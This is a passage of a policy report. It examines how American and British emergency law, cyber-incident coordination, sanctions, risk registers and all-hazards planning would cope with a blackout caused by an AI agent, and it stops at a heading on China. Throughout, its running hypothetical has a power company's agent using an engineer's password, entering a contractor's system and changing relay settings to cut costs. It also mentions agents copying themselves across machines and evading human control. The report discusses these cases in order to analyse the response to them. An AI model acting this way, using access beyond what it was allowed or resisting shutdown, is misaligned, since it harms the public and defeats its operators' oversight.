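American energy law contains a better example of a missing trigger. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, the President can identify a "grid security emergency", and the Energy Secretary can then order whatever emergency measures the grid needs. The definition includes malicious acts through electronic communication, electromagnetic pulses, physical attacks and geomagnetic storms. It would not cover an AI agent that changed relay settings to save its operator money, unless a court accepted that an act can be malicious when nobody bears any malice. Congress covered threats and a natural hazard but left out this case between them, presumably because nobody in 2015 had a reason to think of it.

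An older power, section 202(c) of the same Act, covers much of this gap. It lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity when there is a shortage, or an emergency from "other causes". Such an order would help get electricity to the town, but it would be much less useful if the Secretary wanted every utility with the same AI agent to disconnect it from its control network that night.

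### Who leads on a cyber incident?

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), sets out the federal response to cyber incidents, and its definitions suit AI fairly well. A cyber incident is any event on or carried out through a network that puts, or is about to put, computers, their data or the infrastructure they run at risk of exposure, tampering or failure. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and the directive's opening paragraph mentions malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity. The power company's agent would therefore have caused a cyber incident as soon as it used the engineer's password. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, the economy or public health and safety.

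Congress also made demonstrable harm the test in 2021, when it allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare a significant incident and draw on a special fund to help the victims. The event must also jeopardize information or systems without lawful authority, and an AI agent using someone else's password would seem to meet that condition.

Obama divided the response to a cyber incident into three lines of work. The FBI leads on the threat, which means collecting evidence, establishing who is responsible and finding ways to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security leads on the affected systems and helps victims protect and repair them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support. A message published in the trade magazine Government Technology compares a cyber incident to arson, with Homeland Security as the firefighters and the FBI as the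 police.

Agencies pursue the three lines at the same time, so victims can get help before anyone knows the cause. This already works for accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that now leads the work on affected systems, responded to the outage even though it was not an attack.

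The FBI's role fits less well. Obama gave it the lead because significant incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". If the intruder turns out to be a company's own agent, much of the remaining work is recalling the faulty model. The FBI could ask the developer to do this, since its role includes dealing with the immediate threat. But it has no obvious expertise in recalls, and the directive gives it no power to require one, because Obama left every agency's legal powers unchanged.

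In a significant incident, the agencies usually form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, and they must form one when the victim runs infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Private companies can join, so the AI developer could take part. The group has no overall commander because each agency keeps control of its own people.

Officials also grade incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 3, an incident likely to affect public health or safety, the economy or national security, triggers the high-level federal response, according to the Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016). Level 5, or "black", is an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. These descriptions concern consequences, so they would apply to an AI system. But the full chart also has a column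 for "intended consequence", with entries such as stealing sensitive information and committing a financial crime. An official grading the agent's blackout would have to guess at an entry or leave that column blank.

No later president has replaced this division of work. CISA released a draft update of the accompanying response plan in December 2024 and took comments until February 14, 2025. In late November 2026, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος still described it as a draft in *ΗΠΑ* (2026). The FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies keep their roles in the draft, according to a *Newsweek* article that Snyder quotes in *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*.

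The United States has one agency to help the victims of an uninstructed action and another to investigate it, but it has been slower to choose one to deal with the AI system itself. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommended giving that role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body in the Commerce Department. They also thought the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan left questions about legal authority unresolved. In September 2026, Cilluffo and Sellers were still calling for clear accountability for the risks that autonomous AI poses to critical infrastructure, in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*.

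President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The conservative site Townhall reported in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and system failures, then recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. The group had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, as Hindustan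 Times explained in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report, giving it until February 2027.

The task force reviews policy and may well end by recommending a lead agency. It is less clear who would call whom if an agent got loose before then. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found in early November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the group. Experts told him that this could hamper its work with the companies that run critical infrastructure, which would be the ones calling for help.

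### What a crime requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Its central offenses involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or knowingly sending it code with the intent to cause damage. Congress defined "person" broadly, to include companies, government bodies and any "legal or other entity". But a computer program has no legal existence of its own, so a prosecutor has to charge a human being or an organization and prove a state of mind.

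The operator is the obvious candidate for prosecution, but in the blackout case the power company would probably escape conviction. The Act punishes reckless damage only when the defendant broke in intentionally, and the company never meant its agent to enter the contractor's system. Carelessly giving the agent too much access is not enough. If the company learned what the agent was doing and let it continue because of the savings, a jury might decide that the company had adopted the break-in as its own.

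In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave CISA thirty days to issue directives and guidance on speeding up cyber defenses and told the Attorney General to prioritize AI-assisted computer crime. According to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order covers the use of AI agents to illegally access data for unlawful purposes. That description does not cover an agent that steals data without anyone directing it to.

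The need for a guilty person affects the investigation as well as the trial. To search a company's servers, the FBI needs probable cause to believe that it will find evidence of a crime. That is easy to show while the intruder is unknown. Once the operator announces that the intruder was its own agent, acting without instructions to break in, the case for a warrant weakens, just when investigators have learned whose logs they need. They don't have to take the company's word and can still look into whether an outsider hijacked the agent, but an honest operator that refuses to hand over its logs could be harder to search than a suspected criminal.

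Victims may sue under the Act, but Congress excluded claims over negligently designed software. A hospital that lost power would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, as it would after any other industrial accident.

### What sanctions require

The power to impose sanctions depends on where a threat comes from. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can freeze property in response to an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. In 2015, Obama used that law to issue Executive Order 13694, which created sanctions for cyberattacks. Trump amended the order in June 2025 so that it covers only foreign persons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) presents the change as part of a focus on foreign cyber threats.

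The order therefore doesn't cover an American company's agent, however much damage the agent does. It may cover a foreign company's agent, because it includes activities with the "purpose or effect" of harming critical infrastructure, among other things. That wording could let the Treasury sanction a foreign developer for harm that nobody intended, which is rare for a law designed for hostile actors.

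Sanctions on the agent itself would achieve little. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency that ran partly on programs nobody could change or shut down. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block those programs, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. An AI system that kept copying itself from one rented machine to another would raise a similar problem.

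### Britain's emergency powers

Britain keeps its general emergency powers in one law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Parliament defined an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, communications, transport, or supplies of energy, money, food or water. A threat to welfare or the environment counts whatever its cause, so a serious blackout would qualify even if an AI agent had caused it.

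The cause does matter for national security. If an agent copied thousands of classified files and did nothing else, it would damage the country's security without harming welfare or the environment. The Act would not apply, because the agent's actions would be neither war nor terrorism. This gap is probably not a serious concern, since emergency regulations would be an odd way to deal with stolen files.

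In an emergency, ministers can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, for example to requisition property or restrict movement. The regulations must be proportionate and urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow, too weak or too uncertain to rely on. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, including during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new statute.

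The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre wanted a British AI bill to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis, and to require the companies to report serious incidents. TIME gave terrorist attacks and the disruption of critical infrastructure as examples of the AI-enabled disasters the Centre had in mind.

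A minister could try to do most of this with emergency regulations, but only once an emergency had begun or was about to, and officials would be writing the rules during the crisis. The Act does not let them demand a developer's test results a month earlier, when the results would be most useful. British regulations would also be hard to enforce against a company with its staff and servers in California. An AI bill would have the same problem, though a company that had known about its duties for a year would be more likely to have someone ready to respond. The Centre's conclusion is about right as a description of what ministers could get done on the first day, but it is too strong if it means that they would have no legal basis for acting.

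The power to order a shutdown also works only if somebody can carry out the order. According to written evidence that the UK Parliament published on a critical infrastructure bill, nothing requires operators to have a way of disabling an autonomous system in place before a crisis begins. An operator with no fallback also has an incentive to keep a compromised system running, because the alternative is a loss of service. The submission describes this as the most important weakness for the committee to examine. In the power company's case, engineers who had let the agent run the network for two years might be nervous about switching it off.

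Legislation has moved slowly. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer took up a colleague's call for an AI bill covering all sectors and suggested that a committee of both Houses examine the proposals first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which UnHerd (2026) described as a demand for controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The bill is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and it would not obviously help an official who had to respond immediately to a rogue agent.

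*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) comes closer to filling both gaps. A government agency would have the right to extensive access to an AI system to find the cause of an incident, and would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The proposal covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so the power company's agent might fall outside it.

### Britain's lead departments

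The Cabinet Office decides in advance which department will lead on each kind of emergency. The environment department leads on flooding in England, the health department on pandemics, and the Home Office on terrorism. The lead department plans for the emergency as well as managing it, so an emergency without a lead department may also lack a plan.

In a blackout, the energy department would lead on restoring power whatever the cause, and the police would investigate if they suspected a crime. The investigation might not lead to a prosecution, because British computer-crime law, like the American statute, requires a person with a guilty state of mind.

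Choosing a lead department is harder when an agent is moving through several companies' networks and has not yet broken anything the public would notice. The Home Office has a claim if this is a crime, and the science and technology department has one because it is responsible for AI policy. The National Cyber Security Centre probably has the most useful staff, but it advises victims and can't give orders to an AI company. The Cabinet Office can name a lead on the day without a new law, but that department will have had no chance to rehearse and may not know whom to call at the developer.

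### Do governors already have too much power?

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raised the opposite worry, that fear of an AI emergency will lead officials to claim emergency powers too early and keep them too long. The institute does not deny that a real AI emergency could happen. As evidence of the fear, it cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Many American states wrote their emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but defined a disaster so broadly that any "man-made" event threatening life or property may count. Declaring a disaster can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

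The pandemic gives this argument some support. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also passed limits. These reforms all came after governors had used the powers, and the institute thinks this timing made them more partisan than necessary.

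It proposes four reforms for AI emergencies but numbers only three. First, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. Second, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within, say, 14 days. Finally, declarations should expire after a fixed period, with a new vote and new evidence required for each renewal, and legislators should specify which powers apply to AI incidents and rule out the most sweeping ones.

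The time limits are sensible and would do little to hinder the response in a real emergency. Britain already sets tighter limits on its emergency regulations. The objective trigger is more difficult. The institute maintains that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours, but an independent body can't establish that an AI system caused a blackout until it has the operator's logs, which could take days. It would be better to let a governor act at once on the physical effects, such as a hospital without power, and to require the technical finding when the legislature votes on whether to continue the emergency.

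The case for limiting the powers themselves is stronger, because existing emergency powers are badly suited to AI. Governors can close roads and requisition buildings, but neither does much to stop a computer program. Cutting off electricity to a data center in their state could stop an agent running there, but it would also cut off service to thousands of other customers, possibly including hospitals, and a copy of the agent in another state would keep running.

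## Does all-hazards planning already cover it?

An emergency manager in the blacked-out town could reply that whether the blackout is called a hazard or a threat has little to do with her job. People on home oxygen need electricity or a hospital bed, the waterworks needs fuel for its pumps, and everybody wants to know which clinics are open. These needs would be the same after an ice storm or a bomb at the substation. All-hazards planning lets her prepare for them once, without guessing the cause, so her plan already covers a blackout caused by an AI agent, even if nobody in her office has thought about AI.

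The objection that all-hazards planning already covers autonomous AI misbehavior is better than the claim that the agent is really an accident or an intruder, because it doesn't depend on what the agent is. It also has more than fifty years of research behind it.

### The theory

The theory comes from sociologists who observed disasters firsthand. Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972), in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, drew on the Disaster Research Center's studies of more than 100 community disasters. They divided the work that a disaster creates according to its source. The flood or explosion itself, which they called the "disaster agent", creates a need to warn people, rescue them, treat the injured, find food and beds, and restore water and power. The response creates further work, because organizations that normally operate apart have to share information, staff and equipment, and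 somebody has to decide who is in charge. Forty ambulances from six towns with incompatible radios pose the same problem whether they came for a tornado or a boiler explosion.

The usual summary of the theory is that response demands are common to most disasters, while the demands of the disaster agent are particular to each. The sociologists' own list suggests that some of the agent's demands are common too, since people need rescue, shelter and running water after most serious disasters. The cause mainly affects how much of each people need, how soon and for how long. Dynes and colleagues thought the worst combination was a fast start, no warning and a long duration, and named an earthquake with strong aftershocks as the closest example.

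They concentrated on natural disasters and left out riots, because emergencies that involve conflict differ in important ways from those in which nearly everyone wants the same thing. They expected some of their advice to carry over, since all emergencies have something in common. But although they were writing for a civil defense agency, they warned that military plans, with their stress on "control", suited civilian disasters less easily than some people believed.

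For AI, the important limit is that their list includes nothing for stopping the source. They assumed that planners generally can't eliminate a natural disaster agent and can only reduce its effects. A hurricane passes without anyone having to stop it. The nearest item on the list is protection against continuing threat, by which they meant dangers such as fires, live wires, aftershocks and polluted water. These can do more damage than the original disaster, but they don't adapt to get around what a crew has done to control them.

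### FEMA's version

American planners structure their plans on this theory. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2025), the latest edition of Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101, gives the standard instructions. A jurisdiction writes a base plan, which sets out who has authority and how the jurisdiction will act, and then adds annexes. Some annexes cover functions that many emergencies require, such as evacuation or sheltering, and others cover what is peculiar to one hazard or threat. The city managers' association ICMA (2026) recommends the same structure to local governments and tells them to put essential services such as food, water and energy first. FEMA's *Planning Guides* lists a guide to power outages, which covers how to prepare for an outage and decide who gets help first. An emergency manager could use most of it without knowing what caused the outage.

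FEMA also works from a list of core capabilities, the things the country should be able to do before, during and after a disaster. The 2015 edition of the National Preparedness Goal has 32 of them in five groups: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. The response group consists largely of tasks needed after either a storm or a bombing, such as mass care and operational communications. But "prevention" here means only stopping terrorist attacks, and that group includes "forensics and attribution", the capability for establishing who or what caused an incident. An official who wanted to know whether an AI agent had caused the blackout would need that capability, but its description covers only terrorists. The separate cybersecurity capability is broader and would be more useful.

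In *Homeland Security* (July 2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined how far the all-hazards idea holds for terrorism. Of the 36 capabilities that the Department of Homeland Security then wanted first responders to have, GAO judged 30 to be similar for terrorist attacks and for natural or accidental disasters. Most of the difference was in prevention, because intelligence can sometimes stop a terrorist attack but there is no known way to stop a hurricane. As further evidence of the overlap, twelve first responder officials said they had long used one command system for many kinds of emergency.

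Thirty out of 36 is a high proportion, and it extends the sociologists' findings to deliberate attacks, which they had not studied. But the auditors were counting headings on a list, and some capabilities matter more than others. An AI agent is also more like a terrorist than a hurricane, because people can stop it if they know how. The six capabilities that don't carry over are therefore the main concern.

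### What carries over to the AI blackout

Nearly everything an emergency manager does for the public stays the same when an AI system causes the emergency. She opens shelters, sends generators to the hospital and the waterworks, checks on people with medical equipment at home, and tells everyone where to go. Much of the repair work is also the same. A transformer that burned out because of a bad relay setting needs the same replacement as one hit by lightning.

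The trouble begins with stopping the source, which is somebody else's job in a storm plan, or nobody's. It affects the emergency manager's own work because it determines how much help people will need. Suppose that crews take three days to restore power after each blackout, and that after each repair there is a probability *r* that the agent causes another. The expected number of blackouts is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*), so

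expected days without power = 3/(1 − *r*)

For a storm that has passed, *r* is close to 0 and the answer is three days. If *r* is 0.5 the answer is six days, and if *r* is 0.8 it is fifteen. A town with five days' fuel for its generators is well prepared for the storm but would probably run out in the other two cases. Planning for consequences alone works only if the cause doesn't change them, and a source that comes back does change them.

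It is also harder to tell when the agent has stopped than when a storm has passed. A quiet network may mean that the engineers have shut the agent out, but the agent may also be waiting for a job scheduled for Monday or working through a login nobody has found. A storm plan doesn't help the power company choose between returning to automatic control, which is quicker and riskier, and sending staff to run the substations by hand for a week or two.

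Responders also have to trust the networks they use. Dynes and colleagues put communication first among the demands that a response creates, because coordination depends on it. When a storm knocks out the phones, people notice. But if the agent has a contractor's login, it may be able to read the repair schedule or change a switching instruction in a shared file, and a crew might act on the altered instruction without noticing the change. A human hacker could do the same, so security teams already plan to keep a separate channel that doesn't run through the affected systems. The emergency manager can simply borrow that arrangement, but she will do so only if someone tells her in the first hour that the blackout began in a computer.

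The last specific task is reaching the developer. Dynes and colleagues observed that authority in a disaster tends to pass to whoever has the technical skill or the best information, which is one reason police departments often end up coordinating the response. When the hazard is a misaligned AI system, the developer is often the one with that knowledge, but it may be in another state or country and has a commercial interest in what the public hears. A town can't acquire the developer's knowledge in advance, but someone in government can at least find out whom to call there at any hour.

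The CleanTechnica opinion piece *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* makes a version of the emergency manager's argument for the period before a disaster. It treats a rogue AI program as a technological hazard and applies the standard emergency management idea that a disaster requires a hazard to meet something vulnerable. It mainly suggests banning AI from controlling critical infrastructure and limiting what any AI program can access. Limits on access are good advice and don't require anyone to predict what the program will do. But a ban on control would not have been enough in the power company's case, because the agent never had permission to control anything.

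### Outbreaks, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Responders have dealt with unclear causes before. In autumn 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella, many of them after eating from restaurant salad bars. Health investigators considered sabotage, found no good evidence of it and concluded that infected food handlers had probably spread the bacteria. About a year later, it emerged that members of a nearby religious commune had contaminated the food to test a way of keeping voters at home in a county election.

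The mistake did not harm the patients, because doctors treat salmonella the same way whoever put it in the salad. But it left the culprits free for a year, and better handwashing in restaurant kitchens would not have stopped them from trying again. Similarly, hospitals did not have to wait while scientists and governments argued for years over whether the COVID-19 virus came from infected animals or a laboratory. But people who want to prevent the next pandemic need the answer to decide whether to spend money on wildlife markets or laboratory safety. Likewise, if a company blamed an AI agent's break-in on a badly configured password system when the fault lay in the model, it would repair its own network and leave the model's other customers exposed.

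NotPetya was an attack, but it spread like an accident, going wherever network connections led. Most Western nations attribute the malware to Russia, according to Crowell & Moring's *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023). It went out in June 2017 inside updates to an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. The drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that collected the updates automatically. The infection reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines around the world within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where its victims included the country's largest oil producer.

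Merck's technicians could rebuild the computers without knowing who had written the malware. Getting the insurers to pay took much longer. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under policies that covered all risks except those they specifically excluded, and the insurers refused because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. In May 2023 the appeal judges rejected this argument. They held that the exclusion required military action and didn't apply to an attack on a civilian accounting company and its customers, so they never had to decide whether Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and just before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement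 Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024).

Another clause in the policies could matter more for AI. It covered losses from a computer failure without physical damage only if the failure resulted directly from "a malicious act directed at" Merck. If an AI agent had shut down the same machines to save electricity, an insurer could argue that the clause did not apply because there was no malice. Merck could still have claimed for corrupted data under the main clause, but it might have received nothing for a factory that had merely stood idle. Insurers face a difficulty similar to the planner's. The New Jersey judges had explained in an earlier case that war exclusions exist because insurers can't evaluate the risks of war. Insurers also have little basis for pricing uninstructed actions by AI agents, and some may exclude them.

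The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 was the reverse, an accident that some people at first took for an attack. In Britain, the security company's faulty update for Windows computers took down the record system that more than half of family doctors' practices used, and early reports described the outage as a Microsoft failure, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Emergency services, airports and police forces also reported trouble. BeyondMachines' *CrowdStrike agent update caused global disruption in Windows impacting most industries* mentions speculation about a cyberattack, which lasted until CrowdStrike announced that its own update was to blame. By 11:30 a.m. Eastern time, the American government had repeated this in CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024).

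The public side of the response was ordinary consequence planning. CrowdStrike corrected the update within about an hour and a half, according to CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage*, but repairing the machines took much longer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million had crashed, and it released a repair tool that technicians could run from a USB drive. CrowdStrike traced the fault to one file and a bug in the program that should have rejected it. It then began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers, to limit the harm from a bad one. No emergency service could have done any of this. CrowdStrike could act quickly because it recognized its own product, admitted the fault, and was dealing with a file that did nothing once replaced. Responders can't count on any of those conditions with a misaligned AI system.

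Criminals also exploited the outage by sending phishing emails and distributing a malicious file disguised as help for CrowdStrike's customers. CISA told people to follow instructions only from legitimate sources. An AI blackout would probably attract fake repair tools too, which is another reason to know the developer's real contact details beforehand.

### What is left of the objection

The emergency manager is right that all-hazards planning covers most of her own job. She doesn't need a separate AI plan for shelters, generators and public messages, and one that repeated the base plan would probably do harm. Dynes and colleagues found that people tend to ignore long, detailed plans, and that an outdated plan can be worse than none because it makes a community feel prepared. But her objection doesn't hold for stopping the source and preventing a recurrence. In the three earlier events,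 investigators, technicians and a software company did that work, and what they did depended on the cause.

The missing instructions would fit in FEMA's structure as an annex, which covers one particular danger. But planners identify hazards and assess risks in the second of the six steps in FEMA's *Comprehensive Planning Guide 101 (CPG 101)*, before they write the plan. If they have no category for a misaligned AI system, or no way to estimate how likely it is, they may never write the annex. Towns are also poorly suited to this planning because they have no power over AI developers. Even in 1972, the sociologists expected that massive power blackouts would need far more than local planning.

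Federal policy has meanwhile turned against the all-hazards approach. In March 2025, President Trump told officials to move away from it in an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. His administration went further in the *2026 National Resilience Strategy*, published in June 2026, declaring that the approach had reached the limit of its usefulness. The administration wants officials to measure risks and spend money where it will do the most good, using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Dynes and colleagues had already given part of this advice when they told planners not to build their plans around 10,000 casualties, since the deadliest American disaster had killed about 5,000. A blackout in one town is well within that limit, whatever caused it.

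The drawback is that a planner has to estimate a risk numerically before ranking it, and nobody has a good estimate for misaligned AI systems. All-hazards preparation doesn't need one. The hospital bought its generator for ice storms, but it will also run in a blackout caused by AI, and ice storms are common enough to keep generators in the budget under the new policy too. No common hazard justifies a list of AI developers' emergency contacts, so somebody in government would have to pay for it because of AI.

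## Where have governments' risk registers and laws put it?

National registers and laws help local planners decide which dangers need an annex. Depending on the country, autonomous AI appears in an analysis of slow-moving problems, on a list of dangers to monitor, or in a law that requires developers to report incidents.

Britain is the best-documented case, because the government publishes its register and ministers have to answer written questions from members of Parliament.

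### AI as a chronic risk in Britain

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers chronic risks, which include AI, in two pages of its chapter on method and summarizes acute risks in a full chapter. Six months later, on July 8, the government published a separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 chronic risks, from fraud to biodiversity loss.

The four-page AI chapter of the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks, and warns that progress may outpace safety measures. Most of the rest concerns how people and companies use AI or are affected by it: biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, easier cyberattacks, lost jobs and lower tax receipts. The long-term uncertainties are about employment and an arms race between countries. A diagram links AI to other risks, and every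 link to crime or weapons involves a person using the AI. The chapter does not discuss AI systems that escape their operators' control.

The omission is odd because the government already knew about the problem. In November 2023 it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety that warned of both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". This nearly matches the planners' division between threats and hazards, with loss of control as a hazard. The government had also commissioned the RAND report on loss of control emergencies, which came out three weeks after the chronic analysis. Both facts are in a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026.

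AI can reasonably be called a chronic risk. The briefing describes two ways of losing control, taken from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI systems properly because the systems' decisions come too fast, are too hard to understand, or have usually been right. In the active kind, the systems themselves undermine human control. The passive kind is a good example of a chronic risk. If the power company's engineers let an agent run the network for two years and forgot how to do it by hand, nobody could name the day the emergency began. The blackout, though, is a discrete event with a start time.

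Planners already treat climate change as a chronic risk, and the floods and heatwaves it makes worse as separate acute risks with their own scenarios and scores. For autonomous AI, the government has published a chronic risk entry but no corresponding acute one.

The distinction matters because the two documents use different methods. Analysts thought probabilities were less useful for slow, systemic problems, so they based the chronic document on workshops and imagined futures. It has no likelihood scores or reasonable worst-case scenarios. It lists example mitigations for each risk, with a warning that these may not represent current government policy. One of the 26 risks, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment, only a note that the analysis is under review.

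According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the officials who own each risk in the acute register must provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. This should work for cyberattacks, because the owner of that entry has to ask how AI helps attackers. It does not help with an AI agent acting on its own, because the register has no entry for that risk and so no official who owns it.

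### What ministers told Parliament

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility in his annual threat speech of autonomous AI systems that evade human control. "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. MI5 mostly deals with people who do mean harm, so he was extending its interest to something the official definition of a threat would exclude.

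On February 20, 2026, an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later without saying yes or no. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that AI already features as a chronic risk. He added that the science department has its own AI risk register, which covers areas from defense to the economy and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

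The answer shows that officials had thought about the problem in enough detail to write scenarios, but not what they planned to do if one came true. The kind of register also matters. Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, had explained two months earlier that every risk in the classified national assessment has a lead department. A scenario that appears only in one department's own register has no such standing with the others, and the police or the energy department may never have seen it.

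On the same day, the science department was also asked, more directly, what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In his answer on March 5, Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible, described research instead (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was studying whether AI could evade human control and how inclined models are to misbehave. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research into making AI systems follow human goals. This work may help prevent a rogue agent, but it does not coordinate a response to one.

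He could have mentioned the Central AI Risk Function, which, according to the Lords briefing, was set up in the science department in autumn 2023 to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks, including loss of control. Perhaps it was left out because its work was mostly analysis, or because whoever drafted the reply didn't think of it. A few lines in a written answer are weak evidence that no arrangement existed, but better evidence that any arrangement that did exist was not prominent enough to come to mind.

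Another question later that month was about how the AI Security Institute systematically learns of incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan first described the Institute's work with leading developers to measure what advanced AI can do. The Institute would not learn from a developer's test results that a power company's agent had just got into a contractor's system.

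The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that wanted ministers to have new powers over AI companies, had already published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on February 3, 2026. Longterm Wiki's *AI* covers the Centre's work in this field. According to Whittaker, the Centre had pointed out in its September 2025 report that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies.

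Andy Burnham abolished the science department in his first week as prime minister in the summer of 2026, RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* reports. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and cybersecurity went to the culture department, according to SC Magazine UK. The science department's claim to lead on a rogue agent presumably went to the Cabinet Office too. This could be an improvement, because the team that compiles the national register now works in the same department as the people who understand AI. But the change separated AI policy from cybersecurity policy, and an agent loose in other companies' networks is a problem for both.

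### The register of July 2026

The new register came out less than five months after Jarvis's reply. Defence Online counts seven new risks. The government's guide and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* between them name eight:

- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems
- disruption to data infrastructure
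- a "digital resilience failure", modeled on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

None of them involves an AI system acting on its own. The guide's paragraph on technology and AI would be the natural place to mention this possibility, but it discusses AI only as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The guide doesn't describe all 95 risks in detail, so one of the register's longer entries could still mention autonomous AI.

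The register's new water entry comes close to covering autonomous AI misbehavior. In this scenario, a malicious actor gets into the systems that run a water company's plant and installs destructive software, and the company can no longer see or control its equipment. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood of 5% to 25%. If an AI agent did the same damage while trying to cut the company's pumping costs, a plan for the malicious scenario would cover most of what the public needed. But assessors based the likelihood on what human attackers want and can do, so it excludes the chance that an agent causes the same failure. The figure for the digital resilience failure probably excludes it too, since that entry draws on a faulty update.

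The total risk of losing a town's water is therefore higher than the register implies. Nobody has estimated the difference, which is probably small today. It will grow if utilities give agents more access, and no entry in the register would reflect that growth.

### China's list

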